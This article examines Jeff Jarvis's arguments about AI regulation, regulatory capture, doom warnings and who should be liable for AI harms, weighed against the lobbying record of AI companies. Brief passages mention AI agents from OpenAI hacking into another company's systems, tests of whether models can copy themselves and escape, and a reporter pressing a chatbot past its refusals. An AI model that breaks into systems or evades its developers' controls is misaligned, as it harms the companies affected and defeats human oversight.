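# Jeff Jarvis on AI regulation and regulatory capture by AI companies

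## Who is Jeff Jarvis, and what dispute about AI rules did he enter?

Jeff Jarvis is an American journalist, journalism professor and author who has written about the media and the internet for decades and now writes and broadcasts about artificial intelligence. He likes the technology but distrusts many of the people who run the companies building it. He argues that they use talk of danger, including human extinction, to attract money and to help write the laws that will govern them. His accusation is part of a wider dispute that took shape in Washington in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models.

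### A media critic who likes the machine

Jarvis wrote and edited for the San Francisco Examiner and the Chicago Tribune, reviewed television for TV Guide and People, and created Entertainment Weekly and was its founding managing editor, according to *Jeff Jarvis*, his Stony Brook University faculty biography. He later ran Advance.net, the online arm of the publisher Advance Publications, and has written the blog BuzzMachine since 2001. At the City University of New York, he held a chair in journalism innovation and directed a center for entrepreneurial journalism. He is now emeritus there and a visiting professor at Stony Brook. His degree is in journalism, and he draws mostly on the history of media when he argues about AI.

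His best-known book on that history is *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023), about the age of print and what people can learn from its beginning as they leave it. Jarvis outlined the timeline in an interview at the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Summit in San Francisco in 2023. Gutenberg printed his Bible in about 1454. For the next fifty years printers mostly imitated scribes, and page numbers and title pages became usual only around 1500. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper arrived another century later. Counting from the first commercial web browser, Jarvis put the internet at the equivalent of about 1480, too early for anyone to know what it, or AI, is for. He acknowledged the objection that change now comes far faster than it did in the fifteenth century, and replied that the change has barely begun. He may be right, but a timeline measured in centuries is little help to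 a legislator who must decide about a model due next month.

In *The Web We Weave* (2024), Jarvis addressed the critics of technology. According to Kirkus Reviews, he believes that politicians, pundits, dissenting technologists and academic doomsayers are sustaining a moral panic, or disproportionate alarm, about the internet, social media and AI. He therefore approaches warnings about AI already suspicious of alarm about new machines in general. His most recent book, *Hot Type* (2026), is a history of the Linotype typesetting machine.

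Jarvis is enthusiastic about specific uses of AI. He told the World Economic Forum that text generators might extend literacy to people who are intimidated by writing, and that image generators let him illustrate ideas even though he cannot draw. He also passed on his students' objection that people who write this way may lose their voice and end up sounding like those who always had the power to write. He co-hosts two podcasts on AI, *Intelligent Machines* and *AI Inside*, and edits a Bloomsbury book series, *Intelligence: AI and Humanity*, which leaves the engineering aside. Its first authors include Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the ethics of algorithms, and Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English scholar who warns of a "Textpocalypse". Jarvis wants the humanities and social sciences to have a say in AI, which he thinks computer scientists have kept to themselves.

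Both attitudes appear in *Technology Does Not Belong to the Technologists* (2026), a blog post in which Jarvis answers a set of principles that Altman published for OpenAI on April 26, 2026. The post dates from late April or soon after, since Jarvis writes that Altman has "just" published them. "I think AI's amazing," he writes, and then rejects nearly everything Altman claims for it. He objects that democratization comes through government and the vote, and that a company cannot supply it. He uses the word "mythical" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Altman foresees periods of trading some empowerment for more resilience, which Jarvis takes to mean that Altman will hold on to power because he thinks he knows best. Jarvis's own thesis is that once a tool is familiar and widely available, its inventors are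 forgotten and what matters is what everyone else makes with it.

Jarvis is unfair to Altman on one point. He says Altman asserted that "AI will dwarf" what people could do with steam engines or electricity. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that "what people will be able to do with AI" will dwarf it. The omitted words emphasize the users, as Jarvis himself does. Altman is still boasting about scale, but the two men are closer here than Jarvis suggests.

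Jarvis also does not object to every technologist. In another post, *Rethinking intelligence*, he praises a paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and three colleagues, who argue that human intelligence is not general and that builders should aim for specialized systems. According to Jarvis, LeCun also believes that the makers of such systems could keep them safe by limiting what the systems do. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is built around his research program, so he, like Altman, is not a disinterested party.

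### Regulatory capture and the license Altman asked for

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can take the form of a rule that keeps out competitors. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, describes an example from American broadcasting in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The commission licenses the use of the airwaves. Broadcast licenses were originally meant to prevent interference between stations and to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Wheeler writes that the industry got those obligations weakened or removed, and the licenses came to protect the businesses that held them. Exclusive use of a public asset gave the holders economic power, which they turned into political power and used for their own benefit. Capture can also take the form of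 having no rule, if an industry persuades lawmakers not to regulate it.

Altman made his proposal on May 16, 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would form an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke those licenses, as recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He would also set safety tests that a model must pass before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape from its maker's computers, and require audits by independent experts.

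Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that current models did not need licensing, but that he wanted it for models approaching AGI. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He preferred to test what the model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. He did not want to stop small companies, researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. He was more tentative in writing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold, and registering a model is a much lighter requirement than getting a license.

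The exemptions count against the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge, since the burden would have fallen on OpenAI and its largest rivals. But a threshold at the frontier would also cover any challenger about to catch up, the competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that relatively few companies would be able to build leading models, and that having fewer to watch brought benefits as well as danger. When Kennedy asked who might be qualified to run the new regime, Altman offered to send recommendations. None of this establishes a motive, but it does show how close the proposed regulator would have been, from its first day, to the companies it regulated.

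Wheeler thought the license would enrich incumbents and fail anyway, because capable open-source models were already free to download. He still called the proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because he wanted the agency and the standards, applied to all providers, without the license. Another witness at the hearing, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for a safety review before wide release, similar to drug approval, and an agency able to recall products. He was also critical of the big developers and warned of technocracy combined with oligarchy, so support for approval before release did not come only from companies that might profit from it.

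Unlike Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted use-based regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Altman's license is a form of model-level regulation, which places duties on whoever builds a general model, regardless of how people later use it. Jarvis, who compares AI to the printing press, is much closer to Montgomery's position.

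### The extinction statement and TESCREAL

OpenAI went further on May 22, when it called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of two of OpenAI's main rivals, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

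The executives who signed the statement warned that their own product might end humanity, yet they went on building it. Jarvis considers such warnings a sales pitch. The statement is weak evidence for that view, because it proposed no law and its signatories also included prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It matters to the argument over regulatory capture mainly because it came two weeks after Altman had called for licensing.

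To explain what these people believe, Jarvis leans on an acronym, TESCREAL. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined it for a group of ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of superhuman AI and that they trace back to eugenics. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to remake the human body and mind;
- extropianism, an early and especially optimistic branch of transhumanism;
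- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon outrun and transform humanity;
- cosmism, in its modern form the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe;
- Rationalism, here the online movement devoted to better reasoning;
- effective altruism, the effort to find out where money and work do the most good;
- longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today.

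Many of the people the label describes object that it joins movements with different aims and histories, and that it attributes the group's most extreme beliefs to every member. Jarvis gives them some grounds for complaint. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (2026), he treats most of the list as the creed of a single cult, and presents longtermism as the doctrine that the future that matters is whatever affects 10<sup>54</sup> people yet to be born. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher whose book he cites, makes the weaker claim that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The glossary also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Rationalist movement, who wants AI development stopped. Shared ideas may well explain why many people in the field take extinction seriously, but they cannot by themselves explain why some of those people build the technology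 and others want to ban it.

### What became of the license

Congress did not create the agency Altman had proposed, and within two years he opposed a similar idea. On May 8, 2025, he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on winning the AI race. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, notes that Altman and other executives had markedly shifted their posture and were urging a hands-off approach. Asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

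The headline of giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* is broader than Altman's answer, which concerned approval in advance, not regulation as a whole. The question was loaded, and a person could consistently support a narrow license for a few dangerous models and oppose a heavy-handed one for everybody. Even so, government permission before release had been his first recommendation in 2023, and he did not defend it when given the chance. Critics have since attacked OpenAI from the opposite side. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports the complaint that the company's policy ideas are cover for "regulatory nihilism". Someone who suspects capture can argue that Altman favored a license when rules seemed to be coming and dropped the idea when they did not, though an honest change of mind would look much the same from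 outside.

By the fall of 2026, the United States had a voluntary review of AI models rather than a licensing requirement. Sam Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before the general release of its GPT-5.6 models that July, but he did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). In September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that officials may get access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release under the administration's framework. Altman called the review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process".

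A voluntary review cannot shut a competitor out of the market as a license can, but when a company and cabinet officials agree on changes in private, outsiders cannot judge who gave way to whom. On September 12, leaders of three of the biggest AI firms seemed to agree that the pace of frontier AI development should moderate. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, pointed out that the field had very few meaningful government limits, while bills waited in Congress and the state legislatures.

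### Two kinds of licensing

"Licensing" has two meanings in debates about AI, and a person can favor either kind without the other. Altman proposed model licensing, which would require government permission to build or release a powerful model. Jarvis has written far more about content licensing, which means getting permission and paying to use copyrighted work, such as the newspaper articles on which a company trains its model.

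Jarvis is not known to have said whether he supports Altman's proposed agency. His closest known comment is from the 2023 interview with the World Economic Forum. He described both sides of the dispute over open-source models, said the debate should run its course, and added that it was probably foolish to think anyone could control all of this.

Jarvis testified to the Senate on AI and journalism in January 2024. In *In the echo chamber*, written afterward, he rejects the idea that AI companies should have to pay for every piece of media they use. He considers training a model on published text fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He acknowledges that quoting paywalled articles in a model's answers raises separate questions. This position puts him on the AI companies' side against newspaper and magazine publishers, whom he accuses of seeking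 protection from the politicians their journalists are supposed to cover.

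## Why does Jarvis say that warnings of doom serve AI companies?

Jarvis may side with AI companies on copyright, but he does not trust what their leaders say about the dangers of AI. He gives his fullest explanation in two blog posts written about two and a half years apart.

### A boast and a request

The earlier post, *Demote the doomsters* (2024), is about a paper in the journal Science, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Its 25 authors warned that people might irreversibly lose control of AI systems, which could then use biological and other weapons, and that humanity might not survive. Jarvis calls this a mix of moral panic and technological determinism, the belief that a technology shapes society whatever people choose to do with it. He also sees vanity in it. Media scholars call people's tendency to think that persuasion works on others more than on themselves the third-person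 effect. Jarvis sees this effect in the paper's prediction that AI will gain human trust and influence decision-makers, because he says the doomsters expect the machine to outsmart everybody except perhaps themselves.

He then makes up a speech for the "AI boys". They boast that the machine they are building will destroy worlds, and ask the listener to invest in them. The speech ends: "And let me write the laws that will govern what I do."

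Jarvis makes three separate accusations in the post. He says the warnings are self-serving, because they make the speaker look powerful and attract investors. He says they distract from harms that AI already does, such as bias, fraud, environmental damage and the mistreatment of workers who clean the data. And he says they give the companies control over the rules. Any of these could be true without the others. A warning given for entirely selfless reasons can still draw news coverage away from other problems, and a company can use alarm to raise money and then fail to get the legislation it wants.

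The Science paper was an odd target for Jarvis's accusation about control. Most of its authors were academics, including Hinton and Bengio, and they wanted governments to be ready to license the most capable future models and halt their development if necessary. His accusation about distraction is stronger, since the paper mentions social injustice and surveillance only briefly before it turns to catastrophe.

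Jarvis wrote the later post, the glossary of November 9, 2026, after the midterm elections. Politico had credited "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" with uniting against the AI companies and their data centers, but its headline called the winners "AI doomers". Jarvis thinks the headline was backwards. To him, the doomers are the people who say their own technology could doom humankind and conclude that they should have "unfettered control over it". He argues that they give "safety", "regulation", "humanity", "doom" and "future" their own meanings in order to confuse the public. For example, he says they use "environment" to mean the universe they hope to colonize, and "altruism" to mean a philanthropy that began with mosquito nets and ended up investing in superintelligent AI.

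### His opponents in their own words

The glossary is least reliable on what other people believe. Jarvis calls Yudkowsky the "primary prophet" of doom and says Yudkowsky wants all AI stopped until humanity is ready, or else destroyed with thermonuclear weapons so that the survivors learn their lesson. In his actual proposal, a March 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

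That is an extreme position, and Jarvis is right that it stretches the ordinary meaning of "safety". But risking nuclear war to enforce a ban is different from proposing to bomb AI with nuclear weapons, and the lesson for the survivors does not appear in the essay. Yudkowsky also does not fit Jarvis's definition of a doomer, because he does not run an AI company and the ban he wants would close all of them.

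Jarvis treats Amodei's charity similarly. He quotes a New York Times profile about a 2010 blog post in which Amodei compared a tuberculosis charity with one that helped vaccinate children, and guessed that an adult's death was two or three times worse than an infant's. Jarvis calls this kind of reasoning a bridge to eugenics. Many people will find the guess repellent, but health economists routinely weigh deaths at different ages when they compare programs, and eugenics is about who should be born. Jarvis also simplifies the history of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind several of the ideas in the glossary. He says Oxford ousted Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute when racist emails from Bostrom's past came to light. According to the institute, the university had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020, more than two years before the scandal.

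### Believers who also want money

Jarvis describes OpenAI as full of "true believers" and also says that people like them are after money and power. Both can be true, because someone who thinks a machine could save or destroy humanity, and that he is one of the few who understand it, has a strong reason to want the money to build it and a say in its rules. Jarvis comes close to making this argument in his entry on altruism, where he says that effective altruists think they know best how to invest society's wealth and so should have more of it.

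Jarvis's charge of deliberate confusion is harder to reconcile with a sincere belief in doom. Someone who really expects extinction will use "safety" to mean preventing it, and if the public takes the word to mean something else, that is a misunderstanding. Jarvis's main evidence is a headline, which was written by Politico rather than by the people he accuses.

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, makes a version of the argument that does not depend on deceit in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026). He was responding to a public warning by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Karpf writes that the insiders mean what they say and that their warnings are more than marketing, but he thinks nobody else has to believe them. He says nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, whose members have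 talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He calls hype a "byproduct" of their warnings, so on this view the warnings can serve the companies even if nobody planned it.

Karpf's account of control is also more precise than Jarvis's. He says that Rationalists believe they are more gifted than everyone else, so they want the industry to regulate itself, or at least want its leaders to reach agreements that governments then adopt and enforce. He expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to break any promise that becomes inconvenient, because each of them wants to win. Yudkowsky's demand for a treaty shows that Karpf's description of Rationalists is too sweeping, but his worry is fair when applied to executives who propose to slow down together.

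Karpf and Jarvis have the same gap in their reasoning. If a group is insular and ideological, that is a reason to check its claims, but the claims may still be true. Neither man spends much time on the technical case for thinking that AI could escape human control.

Other critics made related arguments in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection play. He says they speak as if they were passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in letting the people building AI decide how the country governs it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares Jarvis's suspicion of the companies but wants strict rules for them. He thinks Trump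 is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The accusation about distraction looks weaker after that autumn's events. Barrett describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where his neighbors asked their congresswoman about both data centers' heavy use of resources and self-improving machines taking over the world. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The coalition that Jarvis himself credits with the election result included both people worried about catastrophe and people worried about children. Talk of extinction may have crowded out other subjects in 2023 or 2024, but by late 2026 worry about one danger seemed to be increasing worry about the other.

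### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, is popular among Rationalists, gives the fullest answer to arguments of this kind. Jarvis would presumably count him among the cultists. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) does not name Jarvis when he lays out the charges, but they are nearly the same three as Jarvis's: that the companies are hyping their product, that they want to distract from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, and that they want regulatory capture. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

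His first reason is that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research higher priority.

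Alexander also points to the careers of individual scientists. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn the public, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, says he is not worried, and he is the only one of the three who runs a $3 billion AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, which probably cost him millions. Karpf expected Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week, but people who give up equity are still unlikely to be doing it to advertise their former employer.

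This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to make money. It doesn't show that the researchers are "just as concerned" as company staff, because the survey figures Alexander gives don't compare the two groups, and researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. It also doesn't settle whether companies make use of a fear that others honestly hold, so Jarvis could accept the survey's results and still say that Altman profits from that fear.

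Alexander's next reason is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a debate on AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety and feared an arms race in which companies neglected it. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

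These dates make it hard to argue that either man adopted the belief as a sales pitch. They also count against the glossary's theory of private meanings. In 2017, when he had no public audience to confuse, Amodei was already using "safety" as the name of a technical field in an interview for people considering a career in it.

Yet the same history lends some support to the accusation about control. In 2017, Amodei hoped that the organizations building AI could be brought to cooperate. Page Hedley, the policy adviser he hired that year, suggested a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Karpf objects to something close to this, an agreement among the builders that governments adopt afterward. Amodei's sincerity does not settle whether such an arrangement would be good for anyone else. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,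 responded to the plan by repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Finally, Alexander says that the plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". This objection applies mostly to the claim that companies want control over the rules, and the reaction in Washington in September 2026 supports him. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a blind race to build a "death machine". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing. A company hoping to be trusted with the rules is unlikely to have wanted this reaction. But warnings that provoke hostile legislation could still help companies raise money from investors. Karpf cites the financial columnist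 Matt Levine's remark that a technology so powerful it might end the world makes a very good sales pitch.

Alexander's three reasons do little to rebut the accusation about distraction. They concern motives or strategy, and a warning can draw attention away from other harms whatever its author's motives.

If, as Jarvis argues, warnings of doom are suspect because some AI companies profit from them, the same suspicion applies to his own side's claim that the warnings are a trick. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) found that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were promoting the story that AI safety is a "psyop", perhaps run for Big Tech. Nothing ties Jarvis to that campaign.

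### What the companies did about the bills

The companies' motives are hard to prove, but if they talk of doom to obtain strict rules that shut out rivals, their lobbying record should show support for strict bills.

The best early test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI opposed the bill, fifteen months after Altman had asked the U.S. Senate for a licensing requirement. The company told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules belonged at the federal level. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it.

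Anthropic took a position in between and asked for amendments in July 2024. Legislators made many of them, dropping a proposed new state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies that had made certain federal or European commitments as already in compliance. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill and that it lost safety and liability provisions before it passed. In July 2026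 AI agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems, and Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that SB 53 did not apply.

Leading the Future, a political action committee, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. Hashim and Irwin describe its aim as discouraging AI regulation. Brockman, the executive who reportedly wanted to know how to win, was paying to stop regulation and did not need warnings of extinction to do it.

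Jarvis's line about writing the laws fits a different episode far better. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators as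 long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

Anthropic answered that the draft contained policies it had advocated openly since June, and Politico noted that the wording mirrored California's laws. But the draft uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to limit when the government may step in, whereas SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophes a developer must plan for.

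Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. He also feared that passing it would prevent a stronger law. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the company as on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill.

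Most of this looks like companies seeking weak rules for themselves. The best evidence that they also want to shut out rivals concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on these models, Nvidia organized an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence attracted attention. Anthropic, which has released no such models, never signed. It said it opposed a ban, but Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, argued that it wanted to ban everything that makes the models good. Restrictions of that kind would hurt some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But a company that sincerely feared models that can't be recalled once released would also want such restrictions, so the episode doesn't show which motive is behind Anthropic's position.

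The record therefore supports Jarvis's claim that the companies want control, but gives much less support to his explanation of how they get it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 with arguments about innovation and jobs. Anthropic does warn of catastrophe, but it asks for milder measures than its warnings imply. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Amodei's plan to begin with transparency and leave binding rules for later is too slow for the dangers he describes. When Anthropic did try to write the law that would govern it, many of the loudest objections came from people who fear extinction, whom Jarvis calls doomers.

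## Would Jarvis regulate AI models or the uses people make of them?

Jarvis would mostly regulate the uses. He thinks that a person who asks a machine for something harmful, or who relies on its output without checking it, should usually be responsible for the result. He accepts that the company behind a misleading product may share the blame, but he resists blaming whoever built the underlying model, for reasons that start with the printing press.

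### The general machine

Jarvis makes the argument most fully in *Demote the doomsters*. He calls AI a general machine, like the press, because people can use it for purposes its makers never chose. He points out that Gutenberg could not design movable type to prevent people from printing propaganda. Nobody can foresee every bad use of a machine that people can ask to do anything. Guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse some requests, only stop the misuse that somebody thought of beforehand. He considers the search for failsafe guardrails futile because "there are too many fools among us". A law that held makers liable for every use would punish them for uses they could not prevent.

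In *A few unpopular opinions about AI*, a 2023 blog post, Jarvis described how Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, kept pressing a chatbot until he got past its refusals. Jarvis wrote that no policy, statute, regulation or code could prevent this. He argued for holding the user accountable, as people would if someone printed something vile on an HP printer and posted it around the neighborhood.

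In his World Economic Forum interview, Jarvis cited a 1998 RAND paper by James Dewar, who concluded that countries that tried to control the press fell behind. Dewar thought it better to reach a technology's unintended consequences quickly and then deal with them. That approach is sensible for false citations and fake photographs, but much less attractive if the first serious consequence is irreversible.

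Jarvis's argument is weak where it moves from developers being unable to foresee "every" bad use to their being unable to foresee any. A carmaker cannot foresee every crash, but the law still expects it to fit brakes that work. The Science paper Jarvis was attacking asked governments to hold developers accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. He says it would make them responsible for everything anyone could ever do with their models, and his argument barely addresses the paper's far smaller demand.

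Jarvis's praise for LeCun's specialized systems causes him another difficulty. If a maker can limit a specialized system but not a general one, then a company that builds a general one is knowingly choosing to give up some control.

### From printers to authors

Jarvis supports his view with a history of who was held responsible for printed material. In *In the echo chamber*, he recalls that the authorities first went after printers, burning or beheading some for what they printed. Responsibility then moved to booksellers and finally to authors. In another post, *Reflections in the 'Woke' Mirror* (2024), he adds that Britain controlled booksellers through licensing and the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade.

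Jarvis thinks responsibility in AI could lie with the model (the trained system itself), the application (a product, such as a chatbot or search page, that a company builds on a model), or the user, who gives the instructions and decides what to do with the output. Some people at the World Economic Forum's summit favored the application. Jarvis thinks they may be right in particular cases, but that responsibility generally lies with the user.

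The law that came out of this history is more complicated, since someone libeled in a newspaper can still sue the publisher as well as the reporter. Unlike a printing press, an AI model also composes sentences. When it makes up a falsehood that nobody requested, the falsehood has no author in the way a pamphlet did. Pearson (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises this problem when asking whether the user or the developer should be liable, since the AI itself generated the offending content.

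Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, gives a different general rule in Stanford Law School's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. He says liability usually falls on whoever deploys the technology, who may then have a claim against the company that designed or trained the model. The strength of that claim depends partly on how much the deployer has altered the model. Unlike Jarvis's history, in which blame only moves down the chain, Lemley's rule lets it move back up to the company that made the model.

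### Michael Cohen's false citations

Jarvis uses Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, as his test case. Cohen used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to look for court cases, and it cited cases that did not exist. He sent the citations to his own lawyer, who put them in a court filing.

Jarvis places little blame on the model itself. Language models "have no sense of fact; they only predict words", he wrote in *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024). He allows that Google's application of the model may have misled Cohen, since placing Bard next to the search engine let him believe it would act like one. But he holds Cohen mainly responsible because Cohen used the output without checking it.

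Jarvis drew the same lesson from Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer whose court hearing he attended. In *Gibberish from the machine*, Jarvis describes how Schwartz got more than half a dozen fake cases from ChatGPT. Schwartz asked it whether they were real and got a yes, then asked for the full text and got that too. The judge fined the lawyers, and Jarvis faulted them for ignoring warnings and failing to verify the citations with other tools, "even Google", which Cohen had been using.

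Jarvis's rule suits Schwartz's case well, because a lawyer has a professional duty to read the cases he cites, but it suits Cohen's badly, largely because of Jarvis's own criticism of the companies. In the 2023 post he called it irresponsible to put generative AI into search, where people expect facts, when its makers knew it had no understanding of fact. In *In the echo chamber* he complains that AI companies rushed their services to market without enough research into harm, and misled users like "hapless Michael Cohen". If so, Google deserves more of the blame than Jarvis gives it. Google also built the model behind Bard, so in this case the same company is behind both the model and the application.

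Jarvis also alludes to Air Canada, which tried to blame its website's chatbot for giving a passenger wrong advice. A tribunal made the airline pay. Under a rule that generally blames users, nobody would be at fault in this case, because the passenger had only asked a question.

### Who can afford the insurance

In *Demote the doomsters*, Jarvis says that holding model makers responsible for everything would at best give more power to rich companies that can afford liability insurance. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar argument that spring, quoted by Willison (2024). Howard said that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could keep creating general-purpose tools. He wanted governments to regulate risky applications instead, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Jarvis is not known to have proposed anything so specific.

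Suppose a law requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on audits, legal advice and insurance.

| Invented figures | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Annual compliance cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 50% | 0.1% |
| A single $100 million court judgment | five years' revenue | 1% of one year's revenue |

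The law has little effect on the large developer, while the small one probably closes or sells itself to a competitor. This assumes the cost is fixed. If insurance premiums rose in line with revenue, both developers would pay the same share of revenue. The court judgment is a harder problem, because a small company can cause as much damage as a large one and has much less money to pay for it.

Open-source developers are especially vulnerable to regulation of AI models, since many give their models away and earn little from them. Fortune (2023) explained after Altman's Senate testimony that these developers would struggle under a licensing system because they cannot stop people from removing safeguards. Altman acknowledged at the hearing that large, wealthy companies might design rules only they could meet.

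Jarvis regards open-source models as a check on OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In ConnectSafely's interview *How to Dodge Techno and Moral Panics* (March 2024), he said that banning such models, as some in Europe were discussing, would make those four companies all-powerful in AI. Meta is an odd name on the list, since it was then the best-known publisher of open models and had a lot to lose from a ban. He gave better examples of regulation that hands power to large companies. He said that Europe's right to be forgotten left Google to decide what the public may remember, and that German hate speech law left Facebook to decide which speech is legal. He added that he sometimes sounds like a libertarian but is "a good old fashioned Joe Biden Democrat".

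In the 2023 post, Jarvis does ask the government to encourage open-source development and investment, so that new competitors can keep the "AI boys" in check.

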